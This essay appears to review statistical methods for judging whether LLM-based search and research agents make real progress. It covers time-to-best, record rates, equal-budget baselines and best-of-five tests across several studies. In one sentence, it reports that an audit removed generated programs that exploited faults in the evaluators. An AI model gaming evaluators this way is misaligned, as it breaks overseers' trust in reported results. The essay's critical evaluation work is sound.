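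If draws arrive at a constant rate from the start, the no-progress baseline for such a plot is a straight diagonal, with half the runs reaching their best by half time. But Chen and colleagues suggest that AiScientist spends its early hours reading, planning and setting up code. Suppose it produces nothing for four hours and then makes exchangeable draws for 20. The mean time-to-best is then 14/24, or 0.58, of the run, which with 66 runs is 2.3 standard errors above 0.5. A test on clock time would therefore indicate progress where there was none. Counting experiments instead of hours removes the problem.

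### A log of 10,000 experiments

The largest of these log studies also has the clearest case of outside interference. Li (*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, 2026) analysed 10,469 experiments that two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran over 27 days. The task was to detect collisions in dashcam videos, scored by average precision (maximum 1). Each agent saw a leaderboard, a summary of recent configurations and a list of failures before it proposed new experiments.

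Four bugs were found near the end of the campaign. The evaluation had used the wrong data split, the code had silently ignored the agents' choices of loss function and pooling method, and the evaluation had run the model differently from training. People fixed the code over three days, during which the best score rose from 0.8478 to 0.9245. Anyone who looked only at the running best would have mistaken the effect of these repairs for a late breakthrough by the search. Li fitted a power law to the running best and concluded that the fixes accounted for most of the improvement over the whole campaign.

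For the main analysis, Li therefore kept only the 3,003 experiments after the last fix and compared their actual order with 1,000 random shuffles. Every shuffle contains the same best experiment, so the final maximum stays the same, and the comparison can only show whether good results came earlier or later than expected by chance.

| Experiments | Best so far, actual order | Best so far, average of shuffles |
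|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9852 | 0.9876 |
| 100 | 0.9852 | 0.9897 |
| 500 | 0.9901 | 0.9944 |

The actual order of experiments reaches high scores more slowly than the average shuffled order. Li explains that this doesn't show random search is better, because the shuffled curve samples from experiments the agents had already selected. Both curves end at the same maximum, so if the actual curve starts lower, more of the high scores came late, as expected when a search makes progress. A run that made no progress would stay close to the average shuffle, and a run that found its best ideas at once and then deteriorated would be above it. Whether the lag is unusually large depends on how much individual shuffles vary, which the average doesn't show.

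Li does report the variation for another statistic, the fit of the power law. The fit to the actual order has an R² of 0.93, but shuffled logs average 0.81, and one in twenty reaches about 0.93. The high R² is therefore weaker evidence for a lawful learning curve than it appears. Nearly any running best fits a smooth curve well because it can only go up, and it rises more and more slowly.

The rate of records would be a better test. For exchangeable draws it falls as 1/t, whatever the distribution of scores. Li estimates that it fell only as 1/t^0.34, so late records were much more common than they would be by chance. But this estimate covers the whole campaign, including the jumps after the bug fixes, so it can't separate the agents' progress from the effect of those fixes.

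The numbers are also not entirely consistent. Li gives 0.9245 as the best score of the campaign, but the comparison with shuffles includes scores above 0.98 after 50 experiments. I would not rely much on the exact values in the table, though the direction of the lag may still hold.

Li had to run new experiments to test whether the agents beat random search. These trained 172 randomly generated configurations from scratch. After 50 draws, the best random score was 0.9648, against 0.9852 for the agents. But the agents' count starts after the last bug fix, when they had already seen the results of thousands of earlier experiments. Even with fair counts, the gap would not show that the agents had learned from their history, because random search also lacks a language model's general knowledge.

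### Six agents on the same tasks

The best timing data come from *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), which ran six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, three times each. All agents used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor. Every run had a budget of 100 steps, with each step being one execution of the validation command, however long the agent thought beforehand. This fixed budget avoids most of the problems with stopping rules and clock time.

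The AI Scientist v1 (unrelated to AiScientist) is almost a control group for the other five agents. It writes a batch of research ideas at the start and then tests them one after another. No idea depends on another's result, although the agent may make several attempts at each. If its draws are close to exchangeable, its best result should appear at step 50.5 on average. With 54 runs per agent, the standard error of that average is 3.9 steps.

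| Agent | Mean step of the best result | Standard errors from 50.5 | Share of gain in the second half | Mean test improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v1 | 48.7 | −0.5 | 11% | 0.132 |
| OpenEvolve | 70.9 | 5.2 | 22% | 0.151 |
| AIRA | 71.8 | 5.4 | 32% | 0.132 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 74.2 | 6.0 | 30% | 0.193 |
| AIDE | 79.1 | 7.3 | 12% | 0.178 |
| Autoresearch | 91.2 | 10.4 | 19% | 0.192 |

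For The AI Scientist v1, the average timing of the best result is almost exactly what exchangeability predicts. Zou and colleagues also split the tasks into nine where improvements were easy to find and nine where they were rare, and the agent's average was about 49 in both groups. The other five agents all build on earlier candidates, and the test rejects exchangeability by a wide margin for each of them.

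Autoresearch reaches its best results later in the run than the other systems do, although it carries only the current best code from one step to the next. Its best results probably come late more because kept edits accumulate than because it learns from past experiments.

Finding the best result late in a run doesn't imply that the result is good. AIRA, which uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose which candidate to extend, finds its best results later than chance would predict, by more than five standard errors. Yet its mean test improvement is the same as that of the AI Scientist v1, whose timing is indistinguishable from chance. Across all 324 runs, the step at which the best result appeared correlated only weakly with final performance (0.10, not quite significant). The correlation was 0.18 on tasks where improvements were rare.

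The share of gain in the second half measures how much of a run's improvement came late, not just when its best result came. AIDE's best result came at step 79 on average, but only 12% of its improvement came after step 50, so its late improvements were mostly small. This may be why AIDE seems to level off early in Chen and colleagues' curves.

The share of late gain, unlike time-to-best, has no universal baseline. For normally distributed independent draws, about 10% of the gain comes in the second half of 100 draws if the starting program is an average draw. If the starting program is 1.5 standard deviations better than average, the share is roughly a quarter, because the easy early gains no longer count. The 30% for the AI Scientist v2 is therefore less impressive than it looks, although all six agents started from the same programs.

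### Crediting a change of strategy

When an agent changes its own search methods during a run, the change may not have caused the improvement that follows. Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, describe an agent that alternates between searching and revising itself. After each block of search, it can rewrite its rules for choosing which candidates to develop, add diagnostic tools or change the instructions for its helper agents. For one programming-contest problem, they plot the scores over the run and mark these revisions on the curve. The run ends with a program that would have won the contest.

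Suppose such an agent revises itself after draw 20 of 100, and the revision does nothing. If the draws are exchangeable, the best result still comes after the revision 80% of the time, and the run sets an average of 1.6 more records after it. If scores are also normally distributed and the starting program has an average score, about 26% of the total gain comes after the revision. The share of gain after a revision is therefore evidence that the revision helped only to the extent that it exceeds what the extra draws would have added anyway. For Organon, the number of extra draws is at least well defined, because failed attempts also count towards a fixed budget, although the agent may stop before using all of it.

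Agents tend to change strategy when they are stuck, which makes a late record look even more like progress. If draws are exchangeable, a long plateau doesn't make the next record any less likely. After 60 draws, the chance of at least one more record in the remaining 40 is 40%, whether the last record came at draw 59 or at draw 3. When the next record arrives, the chart shows a plateau, then a revision, then what looks like a breakthrough. With several revisions per run, almost every late record comes shortly after a revision.

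Even gains well beyond this baseline would not be due to the revision alone, because the revised agent inherits every candidate the old one found. Ahmed and colleagues built Organon so that it can withdraw a revision without losing its population or history. Running the old and revised agents from the same point would be a much better test than reading the curve.

### Other causes of a late best

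If the best result tends to come late over enough runs, that rules out exchangeable draws, but it doesn't show why the best result came late. The AI Scientist v2 works through four fixed stages and spends steps 31 to 80 on what its designers call creative research. If bolder ideas are more likely to score high, this schedule produces late best results even when the agent uses no feedback.

Drift can also produce extra records without progress. If an agent always edits its latest candidate, whether or not it was an improvement, and each edit is as likely to raise the score as to lower it by the same amount, the scores form a random walk. In 100 draws, this walk sets about 11 records on average, twice as many as exchangeable draws, although the hundredth candidate is on average no better than the first. Foster and Stuart's difference helps here because the walk sets as many new lows as new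 highs on average. But the difference varies more for a random walk than for exchangeable draws, so the usual significance cutoff gives too many false positives.

A late best result also doesn't show that the search was worth doing. The agent in the earlier example, whose average score climbs from 50 to 58, has its best draw near the end of almost every run and still loses to blind sampling with a wider spread. Li's campaign may be a real example. The agents spent ten days on models that extract features from single images before they tried V-JEPA 2, a model trained on video. This late discovery clearly mattered, since all of the top 100 experiments used V-JEPA 2 by the end. But it is one of only six options for that component, so random sampling would have tried it within the first few experiments if it was available from the start.

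Finally, the draws may improve only on the data that the evaluator uses. *EVIL* (Berghaus, 2026) uses OpenEvolve to evolve short programs that predict event sequences and fill gaps in time series. The search scores each program on validation data split off from the training sets and doesn't use the test data. Suppose such a search ran for 800 iterations, with one candidate in each, and set 21 records. Exchangeable draws would set 7.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4, and would set 21 or more in about one run in 400,000. The record count would therefore be strong evidence that the later draws were different, even if the final program did no better on the test data than one from the first 100 iterations. In that case, the later draws would have improved only at predicting the particular examples in the validation data.

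## Search against independent sampling at equal budget

The order of the scores in a log can show that later draws differ from earlier ones, but not whether independent sampling would have found something just as good. Testing that requires running a search and an independent sampler with the same model, task description, starting program and evaluator until each has used up the same budget, and then comparing their best scores.

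The budget can be a number of draws or an amount of a resource such as tokens, money or time. If the search reliably beats independent sampling with the same number of draws, its draws come from a better distribution, or at least one with a better upper tail, which is good evidence of progress. If it wins with the same resources, it was worth running. A search can make progress and still lose with the same resources, because revising earlier candidates usually takes more computation than writing one from scratch.

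Suppose one search draw uses as much of the budget as six independent samples, so a run of 200 draws uses the same budget as 1,200 samples. With normally distributed scores, the expected best is about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean for 200 samples and 3.3 for 1,200. The search therefore has to beat the expected best of 200 samples by more than half a standard deviation to match independent sampling at equal budget. Comparing by budget instead of by number of draws matters most when extra samples still improve the best score. The required lead is 1.8 standard deviations with exponential scores, but only about 0.01 with scores spread evenly below a hard ceiling.

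### Matching the prompt

Circle packing, one of the standard test problems, means fitting 26 circles into a unit square without overlap so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for it includes the best known result, a hint to put larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and a recommended optimisation library. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this expert prompt and three times with a prompt that describes little more than the task. All three runs with the expert prompt reached the bound that ShinkaEvolve's developers had reported, but only one run with the minimal prompt did. If ShinkaEvolve had used the expert prompt and its competitor the minimal one, the improvement from the hints would have looked like the effect of a better search algorithm.

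Six runs are weak evidence on their own. If the prompt made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three expert runs would be among the successes one time in five. But Gideoni and colleagues also gave the expert prompt to their baselines, and it made them worse. The best result from independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626. They suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt by adding instructions against errors they saw their own system make. With a different prompt, which included an exact function for computing the radii, independent sampling reached ShinkaEvolve's bound within 1,000 samples.

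Using the same prompt for both methods does not make a comparison fair if one method's developers wrote the prompt. Gideoni and colleagues avoided this problem in their main comparison by giving every method the minimal prompt, though each method may perform below its best as a result.

### Nine bounds at $20 each

The main comparison covers nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 for each method on each problem. Besides independent sampling, Gideoni and colleagues tested a second baseline, *sequential conditioned sampling*. The model first writes 20 programs from scratch. For each of the next 20, it sees three programs, chosen at random from those that ran successfully in the previous batch, and their scores. After ten batches it starts over.

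| Problem | Better | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
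| Distance ratio of 16 points | lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing, 26 circles | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential conditioned sampling did so on six. These counts include two ties. Without them, independent sampling won twice and lost five times. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 45% of the time, so the results are consistent with both equal performance and a moderate advantage for ShinkaEvolve.

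The ties are weak evidence about the value of search, because best scores can't distinguish methods that all reach the best score the problem's formulation allows. On the uncertainty inequality, all three methods stopped at 0.3521 because the formulation allowed only functions with a few terms. When Gideoni and colleagues allowed more terms, all three reached 0.3482 on the same budget. This improvement is almost 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

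Sequential conditioned sampling uses earlier programs but has no rule for choosing better parents. Its six out of nine result therefore suggests that ShinkaEvolve's more elaborate selection added little on these problems. The result doesn't suggest that seeing earlier programs is useless, and this baseline beat independent sampling on four problems and lost on two.

The largest weakness is that ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem. The baselines produced up to 2,000 programs each, enough to estimate how often a sampler with a given budget would reach ShinkaEvolve's score, but a single run doesn't show how much that score varies. In the prompt test, two of the three runs with the minimal prompt missed the bound that the third found, so a second run could easily have changed the winner on some of these problems.

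The setups also differed in smaller ways. ShinkaEvolve could use two cheaper Gemini models as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the baselines always used Pro. Gideoni and colleagues tuned some of ShinkaEvolve's settings because it performed worse than the baselines with its defaults.

### What a draw costs in tokens

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) used enough runs to avoid the first of these weaknesses. It replayed the logs of 600 evolutionary runs with GPT-5-mini, each 200 iterations long, with 40 runs for each combination of three methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) and five tasks. The baseline was 8,000 independently sampled programs per task.

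A proposal (one candidate program from an evolutionary run) used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, depending on the method and task, while an independent sample used 4,100 to 6,000. Proposals used more mostly because an evolutionary prompt contains the program to edit and some earlier programs, and these programs get longer as the run continues. Some methods also retry failed calls or make extra calls to steer the search, so a proposal took 1.3 to 1.8 model calls on average.

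Oved and colleagues compared evolution with sampling at equal token budgets by plotting each run's best score so far against the tokens it had used. A budget can cover one long run or several shorter ones. They had shown in *Evolution or Illusion?* that the best split depends on the task and the budget, so they chose the split with the highest expected best score for evolution. The sampler made roughly six times as many draws with the same budget. The table shows the best score from evolution divided by the best from sampling, with a range across the three methods.

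| Task | Cost of a proposal, in samples | Ratio at equal proposals | Ratio at equal tokens | Gain from the last doubling of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 6.0 | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.37% |
| Cloudcast (planning data transfers) | 5.8 | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | 3.63% |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 0.00% |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | 0.44% |
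| PRISM (serving language models) | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38% |

These figures exclude programs that an audit found to be exploiting faults in the evaluators. At equal tokens, evolution led by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs of task and method, and sampling was slightly ahead on one. Evolution led by 23 to 28% on the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Gideoni and colleagues' table shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with independent sampling doing worse on Heilbronn than both methods that build on earlier programs.

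Oved and colleagues say the usual advantage of evolution is often an accounting artifact, but their results only partly support this. Evolution already led by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs when the number of proposals was equal, so matching tokens instead brought only one more pair within that margin and lowered the average ratio from 1.09 to 1.07. The audit had a larger effect, cutting one ratio from 5.06 to 1.02. Six times as many samples made little difference because the sampler's curve had nearly flattened.

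A lead of a few percent can also be strong evidence of search progress. On circle packing, doubling the samples from 4,000 to 8,000 raised the sampler's best score by less than 0.01%. EvoX was 4% ahead at equal tokens, and both ends of the 95% interval also round to 4%. At that rate, sampling might need an impossibly large budget to catch up. Of the 15 intervals, 14 lie above parity, although the three for PRISM are above it by only about a tenth of a percent.

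The number of available samples limited the budget. At the largest budget, evolution had used only about a fifth of its logged proposals and was still improving, while the sampler had nearly levelled off. Oved and colleagues therefore call their margins lower bounds, which seems right for larger budgets. At small budgets, the comparison can favour sampling. Gideoni and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve starts slowly, so their baselines were more likely to match it early on than slightly later.

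At the upper end of the budget, the sampler's estimate also depends almost entirely on the best of its 8,000 programs. Resampling can leave that program out but can't add a better one, which probably explains why several intervals extend much further above the ratio than below it. For AdaEvolve on Cloudcast, for example, the ratio is 1.05 and the interval runs from 1.04 to 1.19.

The results also depend on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution led by 1 to 7% on circle packing and by 17 to 26% on Heilbronn, much as it did with GPT-5-mini. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the other three tasks, it led on all nine pairs, by 6 to 59%. On Cloudcast, it went from near parity with sampling to leads of more than 50%. The 12 out of 15 is therefore not a general estimate of how often evolution is barely better than sampling.

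### Choosing the unit

The number of draws is the natural unit for testing search progress, because it doesn't depend on prices or hardware. But the search and the independent sampling have to count draws the same way. If a search harness discards broken programs and asks the model again without counting the failures, it gets more attempts than its log records, and part of its advantage then comes from best-of-k selection.

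When scoring candidates uses most of the budget, the number of evaluator calls is a good measure of the budget used. Autoresearch trains a model for five minutes per candidate, and testing one design for an AI agent can cost $1 to $10, so the tokens used to write the candidate hardly matter. Gideoni and colleagues also gave each method 50 programs on ten hard optimisation problems from programming contests. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. Because every method had the same number of programs, sampling could not make up for a worse distribution with extra draws. One explanation they suggest is that a strictly sequential search can get stuck early on a poor approach, which would hurt most when there are few draws.

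Tokens are a good unit of budget when one model does all the work and evaluation takes little compute, as in most of Oved and colleagues' tasks. Counting model calls is a poor substitute, because the calls also get longer during a run. When Oved and colleagues switched from counting proposals to counting calls, the average ratio barely changed.

Money is a better unit than tokens for anyone paying the bill, and the two can give quite different results. Providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, and evolutionary prompts mostly add input. Suppose an independent sample uses 1,000 input and 4,000 output tokens, an evolutionary proposal uses 22,000 and 6,000, and an output token costs eight times as much as an input token. The proposal then uses 5.6 times as many tokens but costs only 2.1 times as much. In Gideoni and colleagues' comparison, ShinkaEvolve's programs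 were slightly cheaper than independent samples, perhaps because it used cheaper models to generate some of them. Prices change, so a paper should also report input and output tokens for each model.

Clock time matters when there is a deadline, and it favours methods that can run in parallel if the hardware is available. Gideoni and colleagues gave each method 24 hours and a single graphics card for each of ten machine-learning contests. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE on only two of them, and sequential conditioned sampling did so on six. Almost all the first drafts produced errors when run, so the researchers let both baselines debug each program until it worked. The independent sampler therefore used feedback within each draw, but not between draws.

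### A search that wins at equal draws

Evolution did clearly better than prompting alone in a study of mobile networks. Operators can divide a cell's radio capacity into slices, some with guaranteed speeds, and a controller has to reallocate capacity as signals fade and recover. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write such controllers as short Python programs, which a simulator scored.

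The design is close to ideal for a fixed-draw comparison. Prompting alone produced 64 independent programs per run and kept the best. Evolution produced 16 programs the same way, then made 12 rounds of four revisions, also 64 in total. Both methods used the same model, task prompt, evaluator and selection rule, and failed programs counted toward the 64. Each method had ten runs. The simulator then tested the winners on 200 new signal traces, so lucky scores during the search could not inflate the final result.

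On the new traces, evolution averaged 0.327 and prompting alone 0.158, with standard deviations across runs of 0.192 and 0.160. The difference is about 2.1 standard errors, just significant at the 5% level. Evolution probably used more tokens, because a revision prompt also contains the parent program, its score and diagnostics. But prompting alone improved little after its first few samples, which suggests a modest number of extra samples would not have closed the gap.

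Both methods did worse than a rule the researchers had written by hand, which scored 0.613. Evolution surpassed that score only when it started from the hand-written rule, averaging 0.677.

Starting from a poor program, which scored −0.048 on the search traces, raised evolution's average on the new traces from 0.327 to 0.529. This gain was larger than evolution's advantage over prompting alone. The program's code contained the simulator's formula for how signal quality affects transmission speed, which the task prompt lacked, so some of the gain may come from this extra information rather than from searching. A fair test would give the sampler the same program in its prompt.

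### Stronger baselines than blind sampling

Blind sampling is the right baseline for telling progress apart from selection, but someone choosing a search method also wants to know how that method compares with the best alternative, which may not use a language model.

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) searched for quantum error-correcting codes, which store protected qubits in a larger number of physical ones. Language models evolved programs that generate codes for many sizes at once. To judge the models' contribution, Cruz-Benito and colleagues added up the highest number of protected qubits found at each of eight sizes.

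The best program evolved with the language model scored 704 with 213,000 evaluations, well above random search, which scored 299 with 80,000. But a genetic algorithm, which made random changes to the same kind of program and kept the better ones, scored 1,037 with only 14,000.

The genetic algorithm's codes were useless for correcting errors because all of them had a distance of 2 or less. The distance is the smallest number of physical errors that can corrupt the stored information unnoticed, and a code with distance 2 can't correct even one error. The language model's search also found codes with distance 12. The genetic algorithm had received no feedback about distance, so it maximised only the number it was scored on.

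Cruz-Benito and colleagues warn that the budgets were not matched either. The evaluations seem to count codes rather than programs, since the hand-written starting program alone accounts for 21,962 evaluations without any search. The comparison still shows that random changes can beat a language model at maximising a simple score. A test of which method finds better codes would need both methods to optimise the number of qubits and the distance together.

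In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test on the autoresearch task itself. They gave agents and classical tuning methods 24 hours of GPU training time each, with three runs per method. The classical methods could vary 14 settings of the training script, such as its learning rates and batch size. One such method, TPE, learns which values are common among good trials and tries similar ones. Another, CMA-ES, samples from a normal distribution that it shifts and reshapes towards better results. One kind of agent could edit the whole script, as in Karpathy's original, while another could only choose values for the same 14 settings.

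| Method | Best loss, mean of three runs | Standard deviation | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting script | 0.991 | | |
| Agent with 14 settings, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
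| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |

The code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 beats random search by about five standard errors. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that it still falls short of TPE, but the difference is 0.0002 with a standard error of 0.0019, so three runs aren't enough to tell which is better. Their comparison also leaves out the time the language model needs to write its proposals. TPE needs almost none, so counting that time would favour TPE. Centaur, a hybrid in which CMA-ES runs the search and a language model can override about 30% of its proposals, has the lowest average loss.

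The agent restricted to 14 settings did worse than random search, even though it could see the results of its earlier trials. This is probably because it stayed close to its starting point. The standard deviation of its choices averaged 3.5% of each setting's range, against 27% for random search. Similarly, in the earlier example, a cautious search loses to blind sampling with a wider spread. The number of trials is a less likely reason. Random search ran almost twice as many in the same GPU time, because a trial that runs out of memory ends within 30 seconds, but only about 250 per run succeeded, against about 286 for the agent.

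A method with access to the history may not use it. LLAMBO, another method in the comparison, asks a language model to predict how well new settings will perform. In the version that follows the original paper, the model was told which earlier trials had run out of memory. Still, 48% of that version's trials ran out of memory, not much below the 56% for random search. The shares for TPE and CMA-ES were 11% and 16%.

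As in Li's campaign, the code-editing agent's lead over random search could come from the language model's general knowledge rather than from what it learned in its experiments. The agent can also change parts of the script that random search can't. Separating these advantages from learning during the run would require a comparison in which the same model edits the same script without seeing any earlier results.

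## Comparing methods by the best of several runs

The scores of two runs of the same search method can differ by more than the average scores of two different methods. Researchers therefore often run each method a few times and report the best run. This selects among whole runs, so the best score rises with the number of runs as well as the number of draws in each.

### Five runs against five runs

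The best of five runs of a new method should be compared with the best of five runs of the old one. Gupta and colleagues ran one simple baseline 100 times on several problems. With the language model Qwen3-4B on a version of the Heilbronn problem, a baseline run scores 0.32 on average, while the best of five averages 0.56. Someone who compared the best of five runs of an identical method with the baseline's average would report an improvement of 74%. On circle packing, where the runs vary less, the same mistake would produce an apparent improvement of 10%.

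A single run of the old method is also too weak a baseline. If five runs of the new method are compared with one run of an equivalent old method, each of the six runs is equally likely to be the best, so the best new run beats the old run five times out of six. In general, the best of k runs beats the best of m equivalent runs with probability k/(k + m). When the old method has a log of 100 runs, the fair baseline for the best of five new runs is the expected best of five runs from that log, which the subset estimator provides.

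### Thirty harnesses and a simple baseline

The baseline always edits the best program so far. Starting from it, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt two well-known harnesses one component at a time to find out which components help. On the way to OpenEvolve, they let the harness pick the program to edit from the K best or, with probability ε, from the whole history. They then traded variants per step for more steps, showed the model other past programs as inspiration, and finally ran several populations that exchange programs. The other route leads to TTT-Discover, whose tree search credits a program with the best score among its descendants and favours programs that it has rarely edited. (They left out the part of TTT-Discover that retrains the model during the search.)

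Gupta and colleagues tested 30 harnesses with four models of 3 to 120 billion parameters on three mathematical problems, giving 12 pairs of model and problem. Every run within a pair had the same number of draws, which ranged from 160 to 1,600 across pairs. Each harness had five runs per pair. The baseline had 100 runs per pair with the two smaller models and 30 with the two larger ones, and the scores from these baseline runs form a reference pool for judging every harness. The study used more than 3.1 million draws. Few research groups can afford to build such pools, and Gupta and colleagues released theirs so that others can test new harnesses against them.

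For each harness and pair, they tested whether the best of five scores was unusually high. They drew five scores at random from the baseline pool, with replacement, recorded the highest, and repeated this 100,000 times. The p-value is the share of these simulated maxima that equal or exceed the harness's best score. They marked values below 0.05 but called them exploratory, because they had not corrected for the number of tests.

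### How often an equivalent harness passes

This test has a more basic problem than the missing correction. Suppose that j of the n baseline runs score at least as high as the harness's best run. Five random picks all miss these j runs with probability (1 − j/n)⁵, so apart from simulation error

$$p = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{j}{n}\right)^5.$$

With 30 baseline runs, p is zero if the harness's best run beats all of them and 0.156 if it beats all but one, so p falls below 0.05 only if that run beats all 30. If scores are continuous and the harness is equivalent to the baseline, all 35 runs are exchangeable, and the probability that the best run is one of the harness's five is 5/35. The test therefore has a false positive rate of about 14% instead of the nominal 5%.

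With 100 baseline runs, p is 0.049 if the harness beats all but one of them, so the harness still passes. It fails only if the two best of the 105 runs are both baseline runs. If the harness is equivalent to the baseline, the probability of this is (100/105) × (99/104), or 90.7%, so the harness passes 9.3% of the time.

| Baseline runs | Of these, as good as the harness's best or better | p-value from the test | How often an equivalent harness does at least this well |
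|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0.000 | 14.3% |
| 30 | 1 | 0.156 | 26.9% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.000 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.049 | 9.3% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.096 | 13.7% |

The test goes wrong because it treats the pool as the complete distribution of scores, as the plug-in estimator does. No simulated maximum can exceed the best score in the pool, so a harness that beats this score even slightly gets a p-value near zero. With GPT-OSS-120B on the Heilbronn problem, one harness reached 0.9540, and the best of the 30 baseline runs reached 0.9496. Gupta and colleagues list the p-value as below 0.00001, but the exact value is one in seven. With GPT-OSS-20B, they list the same p-value for another harness, even though its five runs averaged 0.809 and the baseline averaged 0.830.

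The last column of the table is a valid p-value. With this p-value, the best of five runs cannot significantly beat a pool of 30 at the 5% level, because the pool would need at least 95 runs. On half of the 12 pairs, the best of five therefore cannot be significant. A harness equivalent to the baseline on every pair would pass the published test on 1.4 pairs on average, instead of the 0.6 expected at the 5% level.

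Sharing a baseline pool also makes the errors cluster. If the baseline happened to have no lucky run, many harnesses beat it at once. With GPT-OSS-20B on the Heilbronn problem, ten of 22 configurations passed (leaving out the family of tree searches called PUCT). The 30 baseline runs can be split into six groups of five, which makes 28 groups when combined with the 22 configurations. If the configurations were no different from the baseline, all 28 groups would be exchangeable, and the ten best would all be configurations about 5% of the time. Ten passes are weaker evidence than they look, because this is the most striking of the 12 pairs.

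The averages of the five runs are better evidence of a real effect for this pair. When the harness picked the program to edit from the whole history 20% of the time, its runs averaged 0.92, against 0.83 for the baseline, and fewer than one in a thousand simulated averages were as high. A small pool distorts this test much less, because an average depends little on scores higher than the best one in the pool.

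### One test for all pairs

To test whether one harness is better in general, Gupta and colleagues combined the 12 pairs. They again drew five baseline runs per pair and counted the pairs on which the harness's best of five was higher. Their majority-win score is the share of 100,000 such rounds in which the harness won at least seven of the 12 pairs.

The top harness, which edits the best program so far 80% of the time and a random earlier program 20% of the time, scored 0.914. This score depends on five particular runs per pair, so it isn't a 91% chance that the harness is better than the baseline. A harness equivalent to the baseline would score about 0.4 on average, because a split of six pairs each doesn't count as a win. Gupta and colleagues assume that average is 0.5 when they chart these scores.

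A permutation test avoids both difficulties. For every pair, it mixes the harness's five runs with the baseline runs, picks five at random as a pretend harness, and treats the rest as the baseline. It then calculates the pretend harness's majority-win score. After 100,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share of pretend harnesses that score at least as high as the real one. A small pool raises the scores of real and pretend harnesses equally, so the bias cancels. The test requires only that the runs would be exchangeable if the harness made no difference.

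The top harness had a p-value of 0.023, but it was the best of 30. With 30 independent tests and no real differences, the smallest p-value would be that low about half the time. Holm's correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 30, the next by 29, and so on. The top harness's corrected p-value is 0.678, so no harness was significantly better than the baseline across the 12 pairs.

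This doesn't show that all the harnesses are equally good, because five runs per pair are too few to reliably detect even a fairly large advantage among 30 candidates. Suppose every run of a new harness were as good as the better of two baseline runs on all 12 pairs, which would be like doubling the compute. By a rough calculation, this harness would get a p-value below 0.05 two times in three, but the result would remain significant after the correction only about one time in eight.

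The complete OpenEvolve recipe came last, with a majority-win score of 0.033. Reversing the permutation test to check whether the recipe is worse than the baseline gives a p-value of about 0.02 before correction, which is no stronger than the evidence for the top harness. The averages are again more informative. With Qwen3-4B, OpenEvolve with one population averaged 0.70 on circle packing against 0.85 for the baseline, lower than almost all simulated baseline averages. On the Heilbronn problem with the same model, it averaged 0.59 against 0.32, and only 0.2% of simulated baseline averages were as high. With four populations, its Heilbronn average fell to 0.12. A harness can therefore make a large difference, but it may help on one problem and hurt on another.

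### Dropping weak runs early

If nobody knows in advance which harness suits a problem, one can start runs with several and stop the weak ones. The best schedule that Gupta and colleagues found starts 12 runs with different harnesses. It keeps the five leaders after a quarter of the run, two after half, and one after three quarters. This uses as much compute as five complete runs. In simulations based on the logs, the schedule averaged 85.75% over the 12 pairs, against 84.35% for five baseline runs and 84.54% for five complete runs with randomly chosen harnesses.

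They justify this by the correlation between a run's best score at half time and its final score, which exceeded 0.70 on 11 of the 12 pairs. Much of this correlation is automatic, because the final score is the best over the whole run, including the first half. For blind runs of equal length, the best score after a fraction q of the run has a rank correlation of 3q/(2 + q) with the final best score, which is 0.14 after a tenth of the run, 0.33 after a quarter and 0.60 after half.

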